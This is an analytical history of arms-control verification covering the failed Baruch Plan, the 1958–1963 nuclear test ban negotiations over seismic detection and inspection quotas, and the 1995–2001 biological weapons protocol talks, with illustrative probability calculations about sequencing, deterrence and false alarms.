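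The commission adopted its report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko told the meeting that removing the veto violated the Charter, according to Peter Kihss's *New York Herald Tribune* article in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Truman's *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch* called the vote a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal. But the vote had no practical effect, because the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

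The Council asked for a second report in March 1947. In a speech to the Council that year, Gromyko called the American proposals one-sided and said they were meant to secure a monopoly for one country. In June he proposed the inspection system that Moscow had been moving towards. A control commission would visit mines and plants periodically, weigh and analyse their materials, and make special inspections when it suspected a violation. It would also have its own laboratories to keep up with the science.

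This was a real change from a convention without inspectors, but governments would still have owned and run the plants, an arrangement Lilienthal's consultants had considered and rejected at the start. A separate treaty would have set out the inspectors' powers, in accordance with the ban, and the proposal did not require inspections to be working before the United States destroyed its bombs.

Some of the strongest American supporters of international control had given up by then. In 1947 Oppenheimer met Baruch's successor, Frederick Osborn, to ask that the United States withdraw from the talks. In September 1948 the Soviet Union proposed a General Assembly resolution that combined a ban on atomic weapons, a control body and a one-third cut in the great powers' armed forces. A draft directive from that November instructed Soviet delegates to treat production quotas as useless without a ban.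 The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, so the two sides were no longer bargaining as a country with bombs and a country without them, as they had been in 1946.

### What it costs to go first

Each order looks reasonable from the side that proposed it. If the exchange had stopped halfway under the American order, the United States would still have had its bombs and factories, and would have known where the Soviet Union got its uranium. The Soviet Union would have lost that secrecy, and probably much of the time it needed to build a bomb, because a bomb programme cannot get far once an international authority controls the ore. The same control would have hurt the Americans less because they already had stocks.

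If the Soviet sequence had stopped halfway, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without having any inspectors in the Soviet Union. It could have started making bombs again, because the draft convention did not close the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, but without inspectors it might not have known that it needed to.

A small calculation shows why neither government would go first. Let G be what a government gains from a completed exchange, compared with no agreement, and C what it loses if it moves and the other stops. If it thinks the other will follow with probability p, going first is worthwhile only when

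pG ≥ (1 − p)C, or p ≥ C/(G + C)

The values below are invented.

| Government | G | C | Lowest p at which it will go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader that expects to keep its monopoly for four years | 2 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Leader that expects to keep it for twenty years | 0.5 | 8 | 0.94 |
| Follower that is far from a bomb | 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Follower that is close to a bomb | 1 | 6 | 0.86 |

If each side thinks the other has a 50 percent chance of following through, neither acts, even though the government in every row would gain from a completed exchange. A leader that expects a long monopoly asks for more assurance because it expects to do well without an agreement. A follower that is close to a bomb also asks for more, because it will soon have its own. In 1946 the two governments probably resembled the second and fourth rows.

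Dividing the exchange into small steps should help. If the leader in the first row could give up a tenth of its position at a time, it would risk 0.8 instead of 8 and need a p of only about 0.29, assuming that a follower who matched the first step was certain to match the rest. That assumption is optimistic, and some concessions don't divide well. A country can dismantle its bombs one at a time and replace them if it keeps its factories, but a government that has shown foreigners its uranium deposits can't take the knowledge back.

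Both plans were presented as offering security to everyone, but neither paired each American concession with a Soviet one of similar weight. Baruch's speech left the stages to be set in the charter, so negotiators could have tried to pair the concessions there, but they spent much of their time on the veto instead.

### Which cause mattered

Even without Baruch's clause on the veto, the American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its deposits long before the last American bomb was gone. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value, because if the agreement broke down, the only real sanction would be a threat of war, which no voting rule could prevent.

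Accounts also differ about the Soviet objection. Kihss reported a complaint about the veto, while OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, writes that the Soviet Union abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb. Baruch's text of 5 December did prohibit it, and provided for the disposal of existing stocks, but only as part of a treaty that would take effect in stages. Presumably the Soviet Union objected that the ban would come too late.

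A government that goes first wants some protection in case the others accuse it falsely or keep postponing their own turn. The veto was the obvious protection for the Soviet Union, which was usually in a minority at the United Nations. Baruch's clause removing the veto was therefore more than a distraction, because it made going first riskier for the side he was asking to do so.

Fear of inspection is harder to assess. A country as closed as Stalin's certainly couldn't prove compliance without exposing secrets, and Nic Lewis, a Los Alamos historian whom Summerscales quotes, says that few people expected the Soviets to accept Western inspectors. In 1947 they did accept periodic inspections on paper. Skobeltsyn's letter suggests that this was partly for appearances, but the Americans never took up the offer, so nobody found out how the Soviets would have treated actual inspectors. Stalin was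 also hiding a bomb programme, so his reluctance to admit inspectors can't be separated from his wish for a bomb.

Stalin's wish for his own bomb is the strongest single explanation for the plan's failure. He ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. About forty years after the talks, Gromyko said he had no doubt that Stalin would have insisted on having a bomb. If he was right, reversing the order of steps would not have changed the outcome. But Gromyko was recalling another man's intentions, and he also said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Stalin may have refused partly because he expected to be cheated, in which case the order of steps did matter.

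There is similar evidence about the Americans. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it once had and was negotiating for propaganda. Some officials supported international control because it was popular, or because a Soviet refusal would put the blame on Moscow. Baruch and his advisers preferred no agreement to a weaker one, since they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. Williams quotes Baruch as saying "we've got it and they haven't". The consultants, however, seem to have believed in their plan, so American cynicism can't explain the whole effort, though it does explain why Washington made no better offer in autumn 1946.

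Baruch's confidence came partly from secrecy. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He relied on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he claimed in December 1945 covered 97 per cent of output. Few people could check his reasoning because the effort was secret, and Truman accepted his view. In September 1944 the science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned that other countries could catch up within about four years, which was almost exactly right for the Soviet Union. In the table, Groves moved the American government from the first row to the second. Better information might have made Truman more willing to bargain, but it would not have changed Stalin's mind.

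Relations were also getting worse for other reasons. In early 1946 the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw from Iran, newspapers reported a Soviet spy ring, and the diplomat George Kennan warned Washington from Moscow that Soviet policy was inherently expansionist. Each event lowered p, the chance that American officials gave to Soviet compliance. This explanation fits the timing well, since Truman lost interest in the talks during the same months. But worsening relations were not a separate obstacle, because they mattered mainly by lowering p.

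Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the Baruch Plan's failure was overdetermined. The evidence supports this, though more firmly for some causes than others. Stalin's bomb programme and American faith in a long nuclear monopoly could each have blocked an agreement alone, but the veto clause probably could not have. The order of steps mattered most if the Soviet or American government was still open to persuasion.

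They attach two warnings to their study. The first is that it covers a single case, and one large shock to the decision-makers could have changed the outcome, so they advise readers to learn more from how officials thought and acted than from how the story ended. The claim about a shock is hard to reconcile with their verdict, since a failure with several sufficient causes should be hard to avert with a single change. The second warning is that they had far less historical work to draw on for the Soviet side than for the American. This weakens the verdict because it depends on what Stalin would have refused.

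### Whether a different offer could have worked

At the time, some people blamed the American terms. According to the editors' notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, Baruch told a press conference in October 1946 that Henry Wallace, whom Truman had just dismissed as Secretary of Commerce, had distorted the plan in a letter. Wallace replied that Baruch had "created the impasse" by being stern and inflexible. Oppenheimer, writing in 1948, called Soviet non-cooperation an essential part of the explanation but thought that Americans should also examine their own conduct. He criticised them for relying on UN meetings instead of approaching the Soviet leaders directly, and for praising openness while guarding their secrets.

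The best case for a different offer rests on two proposals made in 1945, before either side had committed itself in public. In September Henry Stimson, the retiring Secretary of War, suggested a direct agreement with the Soviet Union and Britain. The Soviet Union would stop work on a bomb, and the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use its own bombs. In December the State Department drafted a staged plan that allowed a new stage to begin before the last one was complete, so neither country would have had to finish its part before the other began. Byrnes took the plan to Moscow, where Stalin agreed to create the UN commission.

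Stalin gave up very little by agreeing to a commission, though, and his bomb programme was already four months old. Under Stimson's offer, the Americans would have asked him to stop that programme while they kept their bombs, so they would still have been asking him to go first. In the United States, Byrnes had shut sceptical members of Congress out of his planning, and they later worked against his initiatives. A plan with looser stages would have needed their support more than a strict one did.

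A more promising offer would have paired each side's concessions, for example by having the United States dismantle some of its bombs as each group of Soviet mines came under international control. Nobody can say how Stalin would have responded. The cables Holloway describes start in late October 1946, when each government had already taken a position it expected the other to reject.

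## How much certainty is enough: the nuclear test ban talks

After the Baruch Plan failed, diplomats looked for a smaller first step, and by 1957 both sides were suggesting a ban on nuclear tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated over a complete ban from 1958 to 1963. By early 1963 both sides accepted that foreign inspectors would visit Soviet territory, and the best-known remaining dispute was how often. The Soviet Union offered three visits a year and the United States wanted seven.

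*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) points out that each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. An adequacy standard, the level of undetected cheating a government will risk under an agreement, is different from technical detection ability, the chance that instruments and inspectors will catch a violation of a given size. In 1961, for example, an American panel under the physicist James Fisk reported in *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21* that existing American sensors had a 60 to 90 per cent chance of detecting and identifying a Soviet or Chinese surface explosion of at least five kilotons. (A kiloton is the force of a thousand tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about fifteen kilotons.) More data could narrow that range, but a government would still have to judge whether 60 per cent was good enough. The answer depends on how much a rival would gain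 from a secret test and how much the government wants the treaty.

### The network the experts designed in 1958

President Eisenhower refused to open political talks until scientists had agreed on a monitoring system. Khrushchev objected that experts could not settle a political question, but gave way, and scientists from eight countries met in Geneva in July 1958. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes what those scientists knew and what they got wrong.

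The experts thought they could detect tests in the air and under water fairly easily, from sound waves, radio waves and radioactive debris. A test deep enough underground gives off only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The experts had records of just one contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test of 1957 in Nevada. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves of similar size to Rainier's.

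The only method they accepted for telling explosions from earthquakes was "first motion". An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the first wave should lift the ground at every station. After an earthquake, the ground should drop first at some stations. But the first wave often grows slowly out of the background noise, so nobody can tell which way the ground moved first. Small explosions are the hardest to identify this way because their signals are the weakest.

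The number of stations needed depended on the smallest explosion the network had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 posts. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought would identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system based on his proposal. There was no seismological reason to prefer a threshold of five kilotons to one, but the higher threshold kept the network small enough for the Soviet Union to accept.

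Inspectors would have to visit the site of any event that the network could not identify. Estimates of the number of such events ran from 20 a year, according to the Soviet side, to 100, according to the Americans. The Western delegates wanted every such event to trigger an inspection. The Soviet delegates wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

### One set of explosions, two sets of conclusions

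In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests. In January 1959 its negotiators announced that the proposed network would reach 90 per cent only at about twenty kilotons, not five. The Soviet Union refused for months to discuss the new data, but its seismologists agreed to meet their Western colleagues in November.

Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, went through the transcripts and found that the scientists split by nationality on every unresolved question. They disagreed, for instance, about how the yield of an explosion, Y, in kilotons, determines its seismic magnitude, M:

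- American scientists: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet scientists: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For one kiloton, log Y is zero, so the formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. The gap matters because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were bigger than a one-kiloton explosion, while the final Soviet estimate was 3,000. Part of the difference arose because the Soviet scientists excluded readings that the Americans included, from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where the structure of the Earth weakens the waves.

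Later measurements put a one-kiloton test in Nevada at magnitude 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the predictions of the two formulas. The figure for what became the main Soviet test site was 4.45, so Soviet tests were easier to detect than even the Soviet scientists had argued.

Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments or that the American scientists had been told to stress disagreement. The data were so limited that honest people could interpret them either way, and each delegation chose the interpretation that suited its government.

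### From twenty inspections to seven

In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about twenty kilotons. It also accepted a fixed yearly quota of inspections, probably 30 per cent of unidentified events, which it thought would be enough to deter cheating. It expected this to mean about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union, which implies about 67 unidentified events there. The Soviet Union insisted that the number of inspections was a political matter.

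| Date | Yearly inspections the United States wanted in the Soviet Union | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | About 20 | No number |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than 12 | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |

While the diplomats bargained, better earthquake records and new instruments cut the American estimate of unidentified Soviet events above magnitude 4.75 to between 10 and 15 a year by August 1962. Inspecting thirty per cent of these, the share the United States had thought sufficient in 1960, would have taken three to five inspections a year. Khrushchev's offer of three was close to that, and seven would have covered about half the events or more. The comparison isn't exact, because by then the Americans also wanted to ban tests below that magnitude, and more of the smaller events would have gone unidentified. Still, seismology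 alone can't account for the difference between three and seven.

Officials on both sides knew this to some degree. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, and Khrushchev often said that more than three would amount to spying. He had no technical basis for thinking that a fourth inspection would expose Soviet secrets if three had not. In January 1963, the Soviet diplomat Fedorenko complained that the Americans were still tying the number of inspections to the number of unidentified events, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*.

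### What a quota of inspections buys

Suppose that 100 ambiguous events occur in a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 3 per cent chance of reaching the test, seven would have a 7 per cent chance, and the twenty that the United States originally demanded would have a 20 per cent chance.

A country developing a new weapon would probably need more than one test. If five of the 100 events are tests, the chance that n inspections reach at least one of them is

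1 − C(95, n)/C(100, n)

where C(a, n) is the number of ways to choose n events out of a. The fraction is the chance that every inspection goes to an earthquake.

Better targeting also helps. Suppose seismologists can rule out 85 of the 100 events, for example because they happened too deep for anyone to drill, and the single test is among the remaining 15.

| Inspections | 100 events, one test | 100 events, five tests | 15 events after screening, one test |
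|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 20% |
| 7 | 7% | 31% | 47% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% | 100% |

Three inspections after screening are as good as twenty without it. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that the seismologists discard the test by mistake, the figures in the last column fall to 18, 42 and 90 per cent.

The chance of being caught needed to deter a secret test depends on what the cheat stands to lose. As in the Baruch Plan calculation, a cheat can expect no net gain from a secret test if that chance is at least g/(g + L), where g is the value of an undetected test and L is the loss from being caught.

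If the harm to a state from being caught is four times the benefit of a successful test, a 20 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter it. Three inspections among fifteen events would provide that chance, though they would probably miss the test if it took place. With three inspections among 100 events, the harm would have to be about 32 times the benefit.

These figures assume that inspectors who reach the right place will recognise what happened there, which is optimistic when the explosion was hundreds of metres underground. They also assume that L is fixed, although it depends on what other governments do once the inspectors have reported.

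### Why the 1963 treaty allowed underground tests

In a letter to Khrushchev, Kennedy (1963) wrote that on-site inspections were essential "not just because of the concern of our Congress". But Congress was a serious obstacle, because two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve a treaty. Richards and Zavales think that a complete ban would have lacked the votes even if the two governments had agreed on a number of inspections.

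On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, for the first time without also asking for a halt to underground tests. Both sides believed they could monitor the three environments without entering each other's territory. In Moscow that month, the Americans tried once more for a complete ban, gave up within days and agreed on the partial one. The Limited Test Ban Treaty has five short articles and does not mention verification. It left out underground tests because they were the only ones for which the United States insisted on inspectors.

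The American military also wanted to continue underground testing. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Senate that military support for the treaty depended on an extensive programme of such tests. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 of them. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons.

### Who decides what is adequate

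In her dissertation, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), the political scientist Nancy Gallagher asked why governments had agreed on verification for some arms control treaties but not others. Her later book follows the test ban talks from Eisenhower to Clinton. She finds that the assumptions about verification that have dominated American policy shape domestic debate in ways that hinder stable agreement.

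Daley takes from her work the idea that the standard for adequate verification is settled politically. Evidence limits what people can reasonably claim, since instruments have known limits and evasion takes resources, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Opponents of a treaty can therefore use real uncertainty to keep raising the standard. Whenever monitoring improves, they can point to a smaller test or a cleverer way to hide one.

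American officials in the early 1960s drew different conclusions from similar detection limits. William Foster, who headed the US arms control agency, said that his proposed system might miss tests below one kiloton in granite and below ten to twenty kilotons in tuff, a softer volcanic rock. He still advocated a treaty, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File*. In 1962 a panel under the defence official Paul Nitze had estimated limits in the same general range, but Nitze stressed that the Soviet Union could still study most of the important principles of weapon design through tests below those limits.

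Cavity decoupling gave opponents of a complete ban their best technical argument. If a bomb explodes in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock springs back instead of crushing, and the seismic signal is much weaker. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated in 1959 that the signal could shrink by a factor of up to 300. A twenty-kiloton test would then look like one of about 67 tonnes. A government panel thought a factor of ten was more likely, which would make the same test look like two kilotons. Experiments with conventional explosives in 1960 confirmed the effect but suggested a factor below 300. The largest reduction on record is a factor of 70, in a salt dome, according to a 2012 National Academies report cited in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026).

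The effect was real, but its importance depended on whether a country could dig such a cavity, contain the explosion and keep the work secret. The Americans' experience suggested this would be hard. In 1962 they planned a cavity for a 100-ton explosion, expecting it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started building it.

However, some demands for better verification exposed real defects. The 1958 conference had not discussed deliberate evasion, and its first-motion method was unreliable, as the Americans said after their new tests. In 1960 the Soviet Union proposed limiting inspectors to an area of 200 square kilometres around the estimated site of an event and barring them from inspecting any event deeper than 60 kilometres. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device, Gnome, about 350 metres underground in New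 Mexico. Seismologists placed it about 130 kilometres down, so the Soviet rules would have classed it as an earthquake. The real site also lay outside the area that inspectors could have searched.

Some doubts also came from supporters of a ban. Hans Bethe, a physicist who strongly supported one, presented the decoupling theory to the Soviet scientists alongside Latter, who opposed a ban. We therefore can't learn much about whether an objection is correct from the critic's motives. Motives matter more once someone fixes the defect, because a critic who wanted a sound treaty should be satisfied, while one who wanted no treaty will look for another defect.

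Later evidence supported the optimists. In 1959 the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that the Soviet Union and China had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the number was about zero. They had found that, relative to the waves that travel through the Earth's interior, earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions do. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the level the United States wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the 1958 network. But the surface-wave method came too late to help the negotiators, and a senator in 1963 could not have known that it would work.

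The pattern returned in the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union renegotiated verification for two older treaties that limited the size of underground tests. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The politics of verification*, credit those talks with useful new procedures but say the talks also show how people can misuse technical arguments for political ends.

### Twenty years of joint trials

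According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided after a 1973 meeting of seismologists in Geneva that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. They wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments. In July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva created one, called the Group of Scientific Experts. Its job was to specify an international monitoring system, and for political reasons it could consider only seismology. Soviet and American scientists both took part.

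By 1978 the group had a basic design with more than fifty seismic stations, a system for exchanging their data, and international centres to analyse it. It then tested the design in many small trials and three large ones.

| Trial | What the group tested | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Stations sent short summaries of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength | 75 stations in 37 countries; centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington |
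| 1991 | Stations also sent full recordings over fast computer links | Similar participation; a fourth centre in Canberra |
| 1995–2000 | Primary stations sent data continuously, auxiliary stations sent it on request, and one centre processed everything | 60 countries; 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations |

Most of the trial data came from natural earthquakes, so the trials could show how well the network detected and located events, but not whether a government would let inspectors visit the site of a suspicious one.

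Much of this work went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty's seismic network has 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations, and its data centre in Vienna took over the software from the third trial. The seismic network also served as a model for the treaty's other three networks, which detect underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and airborne radioactive material.

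Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1983, explains its success in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear* (2013). Its official status encouraged governments to pay for stations and trials, and it had only two chairmen in twenty years. Governments also understood that taking part did not commit them to negotiate. This was probably its greatest advantage over the scientists of 1959, for whom any concession about earthquakes immediately weakened their government's position on inspections. Governments started negotiating only in 1994, so the group did not bring about the treaty, but it had given them a tested design.

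Better detection has not ended the argument over whether verification is adequate. The CTBTO, which runs the network, says it can now identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, a tenth of the 1958 target (CTBTO 2026). In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of using decoupling to hide its testing. China called the charge groundless. On the day of the alleged test, the network had recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart, both far below the 500-tonne level, but the CTBTO could not determine their cause. Liang reports that the Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Inspectors might be able to settle the question, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. In autumn 2026 the United States blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to detect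 decoupled tests (Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

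## Telling forbidden work from permitted work: the biological weapons protocol

Seismologists eventually learned to tell nuclear tests from earthquakes because the two are physically different events. Inspectors of biological sites have a harder task, because a company could use the same steel tank and staff to grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb. Between 1995 and 2001, governments negotiated a treaty to create a body that would inspect such sites. The talks ended after the United States rejected the draft and said that redrafting could not fix it.

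### Two properties that make a technology hard to inspect

Nearly every technology has both military and civilian uses, yet states have agreed to limit warships, rockets and nuclear technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) therefore conclude in *Dual Use Deception* that dual use cannot in itself be an obstacle to such agreements. They look instead at two properties that vary between technologies.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military use of a technology from its civilian uses. It depends on what the object looks like, whether the military and civilian versions come from the same production process, whether armed forces deploy it in a recognisable way, and how fast a state could convert one version into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. Observers have to look more closely when the two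 uses are harder to tell apart.

Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Inspectors enforcing a ban on armed drones at a drone factory would also see how the country makes its other drones, including parts that its companies sell abroad. Inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little beyond nuclear work. High integration therefore means that each inspection exposes more of the host state's military and commercial secrets.

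Vaynman and Volpe expect a different result from each combination.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles (long-range missiles after 1970) | Inspections would expose a lot, but states need little inspection (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to distinguish** | States need close inspection and can tolerate it (nuclear technology) | States need close inspection and cannot tolerate it (drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons) |

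They call the bottom right cell the "dead zone". To test the theory, they listed every technology that states have used as a distinct weapon or weapon platform in modern times, 24 in all. They left out components such as microprocessors, support functions such as communications, and manufacturing methods. They checked the list against arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010 and histories of failed talks. They then rated each technology high or low on each property, allowing for changes over time, and wrote case studies of 29 episodes to see whether negotiators had struggled with detection or secrecy.

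The results mostly fit. Almost no technology in the dead zone has produced an agreement. Rockets are the most informative case because they changed cells. In 1964, when the superpowers discussed freezing their missile numbers, rockets that launched satellites were hard to tell from rockets that carried warheads. By the 1970s both countries kept their missiles in underground silos at isolated sites and launched their space rockets from pads above ground. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for that decade's agreements, but Vaynman and Volpe show that the rockets had also become easier to tell apart.

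The test is limited because only two technologies ever occupied the easiest cell, and the people rating each technology knew which negotiations had succeeded. A published codebook reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it. Vaynman and Volpe also deliberately leave politics aside, so their theory predicts how hard a negotiation will be, not whether it will succeed.

Biological weapons don't fit easily into the table. Weapons work is hard to distinguish from permitted work, since the agents are microscopic and many have peaceful uses. Integration is low in the armed forces, which have confined biological weapons to a few specialised units, but high in the civilian economy, where biotechnology is used throughout medicine, farming and industry. Vaynman and Volpe describe chemical weapons in the same way, yet those have had an international inspectorate since 1997. High and low ratings for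 distinguishability and integration therefore cannot explain why governments created an inspectorate for chemical weapons but not for biological ones.

### A ban that depends on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It rests on the general purpose criterion, which CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) sets out. Under this criterion, everything relevant to the convention is forbidden unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that suit that purpose. The rule has the advantage of covering pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. But a freezer of anthrax may be lawful in one laboratory and illegal in the next, so an inspector who finds one still has to work out what it is for. Lilienthal's consultants had tried to avoid this problem in 1946 by proposing to ban national ownership of atomic plants.

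The convention provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union opposed inspections, and many Western officials thought germ weapons had so little military value that a ban did not need inspections. President Nixon had already renounced germ weapons for the United States in 1969. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member could veto a response.

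The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly expanded its programme into the largest in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

By then the convention's members had begun to reconsider verification. In September 1991 they set up a group of government experts, called VEREX, to examine only the scientific questions. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993 under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth. It identified 21 possible measures, ranging from surveys of scientific publications to interviews, sampling and permanent monitoring instruments, and asked whether each could distinguish forbidden from permitted work. The experts concluded that no single measure could do so reliably, but that some would be useful in combination.

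In 1994 a special conference gave an Ad Hoc Group the job of drafting a legally binding agreement. The group began work in 1995, again with Tóth as chair, and held 23 sessions in six and a half years (Mahley 2001, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*). By 2001 its working draft had grown to 343 pages, with disputed wording in square brackets throughout. That spring Tóth replaced it with a 218-page "composite text", in which he proposed his own compromises.

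### What the new body would have done

The protocol would have created an organisation, which delegates called the OPBW, with its own inspectors. Its work would have begun with annual declarations, in which each member listed its biodefence programme, its highest-security laboratories, its vaccine plants, and certain other sites that worked with dangerous pathogens or had large production capacity.

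The staff would then have made short "transparency visits", with advance notice, to some of the declared sites, chosen at random rather than on suspicion, to check that the declarations were accurate. If a declaration seemed wrong or a site seemed to be missing, the organisation or another member could have asked for clarification, first in writing and then in consultations. If that failed, it could have proposed a visit, which the host could have declined.

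The protocol would have let a member that suspected a violation request either a field investigation of an alleged attack or suspicious disease outbreak, or a facility investigation at a particular site. An executive council of member states would have had to approve a facility investigation by majority vote.

The protocol thus separated routine visits from accusations, unlike the test ban proposals, in which every inspection followed a suspicious event. Most inspections under the protocol would have been assigned at random, so a host could receive one without anyone implying that it had done wrong.

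### The trial inspections

Several governments ran trials to see whether inspections would work. In 1993 the Netherlands and Canada reported on a joint trial at a large vaccine plant, and Britain reported on one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. Britain and Brazil held a joint practice visit in 1996, and other countries ran their own trials during the protocol talks.

The trials varied, but the visitors generally heard a briefing, toured the site, questioned staff and looked at records. The hosts used managed access, a set of rules that let them shield unrelated secrets while still letting visitors check compliance. For example, a host might cover a control panel but let the visitors see the size of the tank behind it. Visitors generally reported that they could confirm what the site did, and hosts generally reported that they had protected their commercial information.

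Supporters of the protocol took the trial visits as evidence that visits were practical. The American drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, was not persuaded. It could accept investigations of specific accusations under strict conditions, but it opposed routine visits. The trial hosts had volunteered and their visitors had no reason to steal anything, but a team that included a competitor's former employee might behave differently.

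A more important gap for verification was that the trials took place at innocent sites, so they could measure how often inspectors raise false alarms but not how often they would catch a real violation. A few trials give little evidence even about false alarms. If inspectors wrongly suspected 5 per cent of innocent sites, twelve trials would still produce no false alarm 54 per cent of the time (0.95 to the twelfth power). It would take 59 trials without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 5 per cent.

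Better evidence on detection came from countries that were hiding weapons programmes. In January 1991 American and British specialists visited four Soviet biological institutes. Their hosts obstructed them and denied having an offensive programme, but the visitors left convinced that they had seen one. In Iraq, UN inspectors visited Al Hakam, a plant that Iraq said made animal feed. They later learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents at Al Hakam.

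These cases show that inspectors can recognise a weapons programme despite dual use, but in both cases they had information that helped them choose which sites to inspect. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, had described the Soviet programme. The inspectors in Iraq had import records, as well as far greater powers than any ordinary treaty would give them.

Russian specialists visited several American sites in 1994 under a separate agreement, including a Pfizer plant in Indiana that the US Army had built during the Second World War to make anthrax bombs. Pfizer had long since converted it to make antibiotics, but a suspicious visitor could still see large fermenters in a building designed for germ warfare. American companies remembered the visit when they considered the protocol.

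### Four true alarms and 250 false ones

Suppose the world has 5,000 relevant sites, and five are doing forbidden work. Inspectors visit all 5,000. They correctly suspect 80 per cent of the violators and wrongly suspect 5 per cent of the innocent sites. They raise four true alarms and about 250 false ones (5 per cent of 4,995). A suspected site has only a 1.6 per cent chance of being guilty, even though the inspectors judged most sites correctly. These numbers are invented, but any search for something rare runs into the same difficulty.

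Defenders of the protocol, such as Graham Pearson, a former head of Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment at Porton Down, argued that routine visits would keep declarations honest, make cheating harder and clear up doubts before they turned into accusations. They did not expect a routine visit to prove anyone guilty. On this view, an alarm is only a reason to ask more questions. The table shows the results of repeated checks on the 5,000 sites, assuming that each check is as accurate as the first and independent of it.

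| Stage | Violators under suspicion | Innocent sites under suspicion | Chance that a suspected site is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any visit | 5 | 4,995 | 0.1% |
| After one visit | 4 | 250 | 1.6% |
| After a second check | 3.2 | 12.5 | 20% |
| After a third check | 2.6 | 0.6 | 80% |

Clarification can therefore turn a nearly worthless alarm into a serious one, though by the third check about half the violators have escaped. This assumes that the checks are independent, which is optimistic. A vaccine plant that looks suspicious because it has spare fermenters will look just as suspicious to the next team. A useful second check has to use different evidence, such as purchase records or interviews with former staff.

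Outside information helps even more. If intelligence already puts the chance that a site is doing forbidden work at 50 per cent, one alarm with the same error rates raises it to 94 per cent. The inspectors at the Soviet institutes were in roughly this position, and it is a good argument for investigations that follow a specific accusation.

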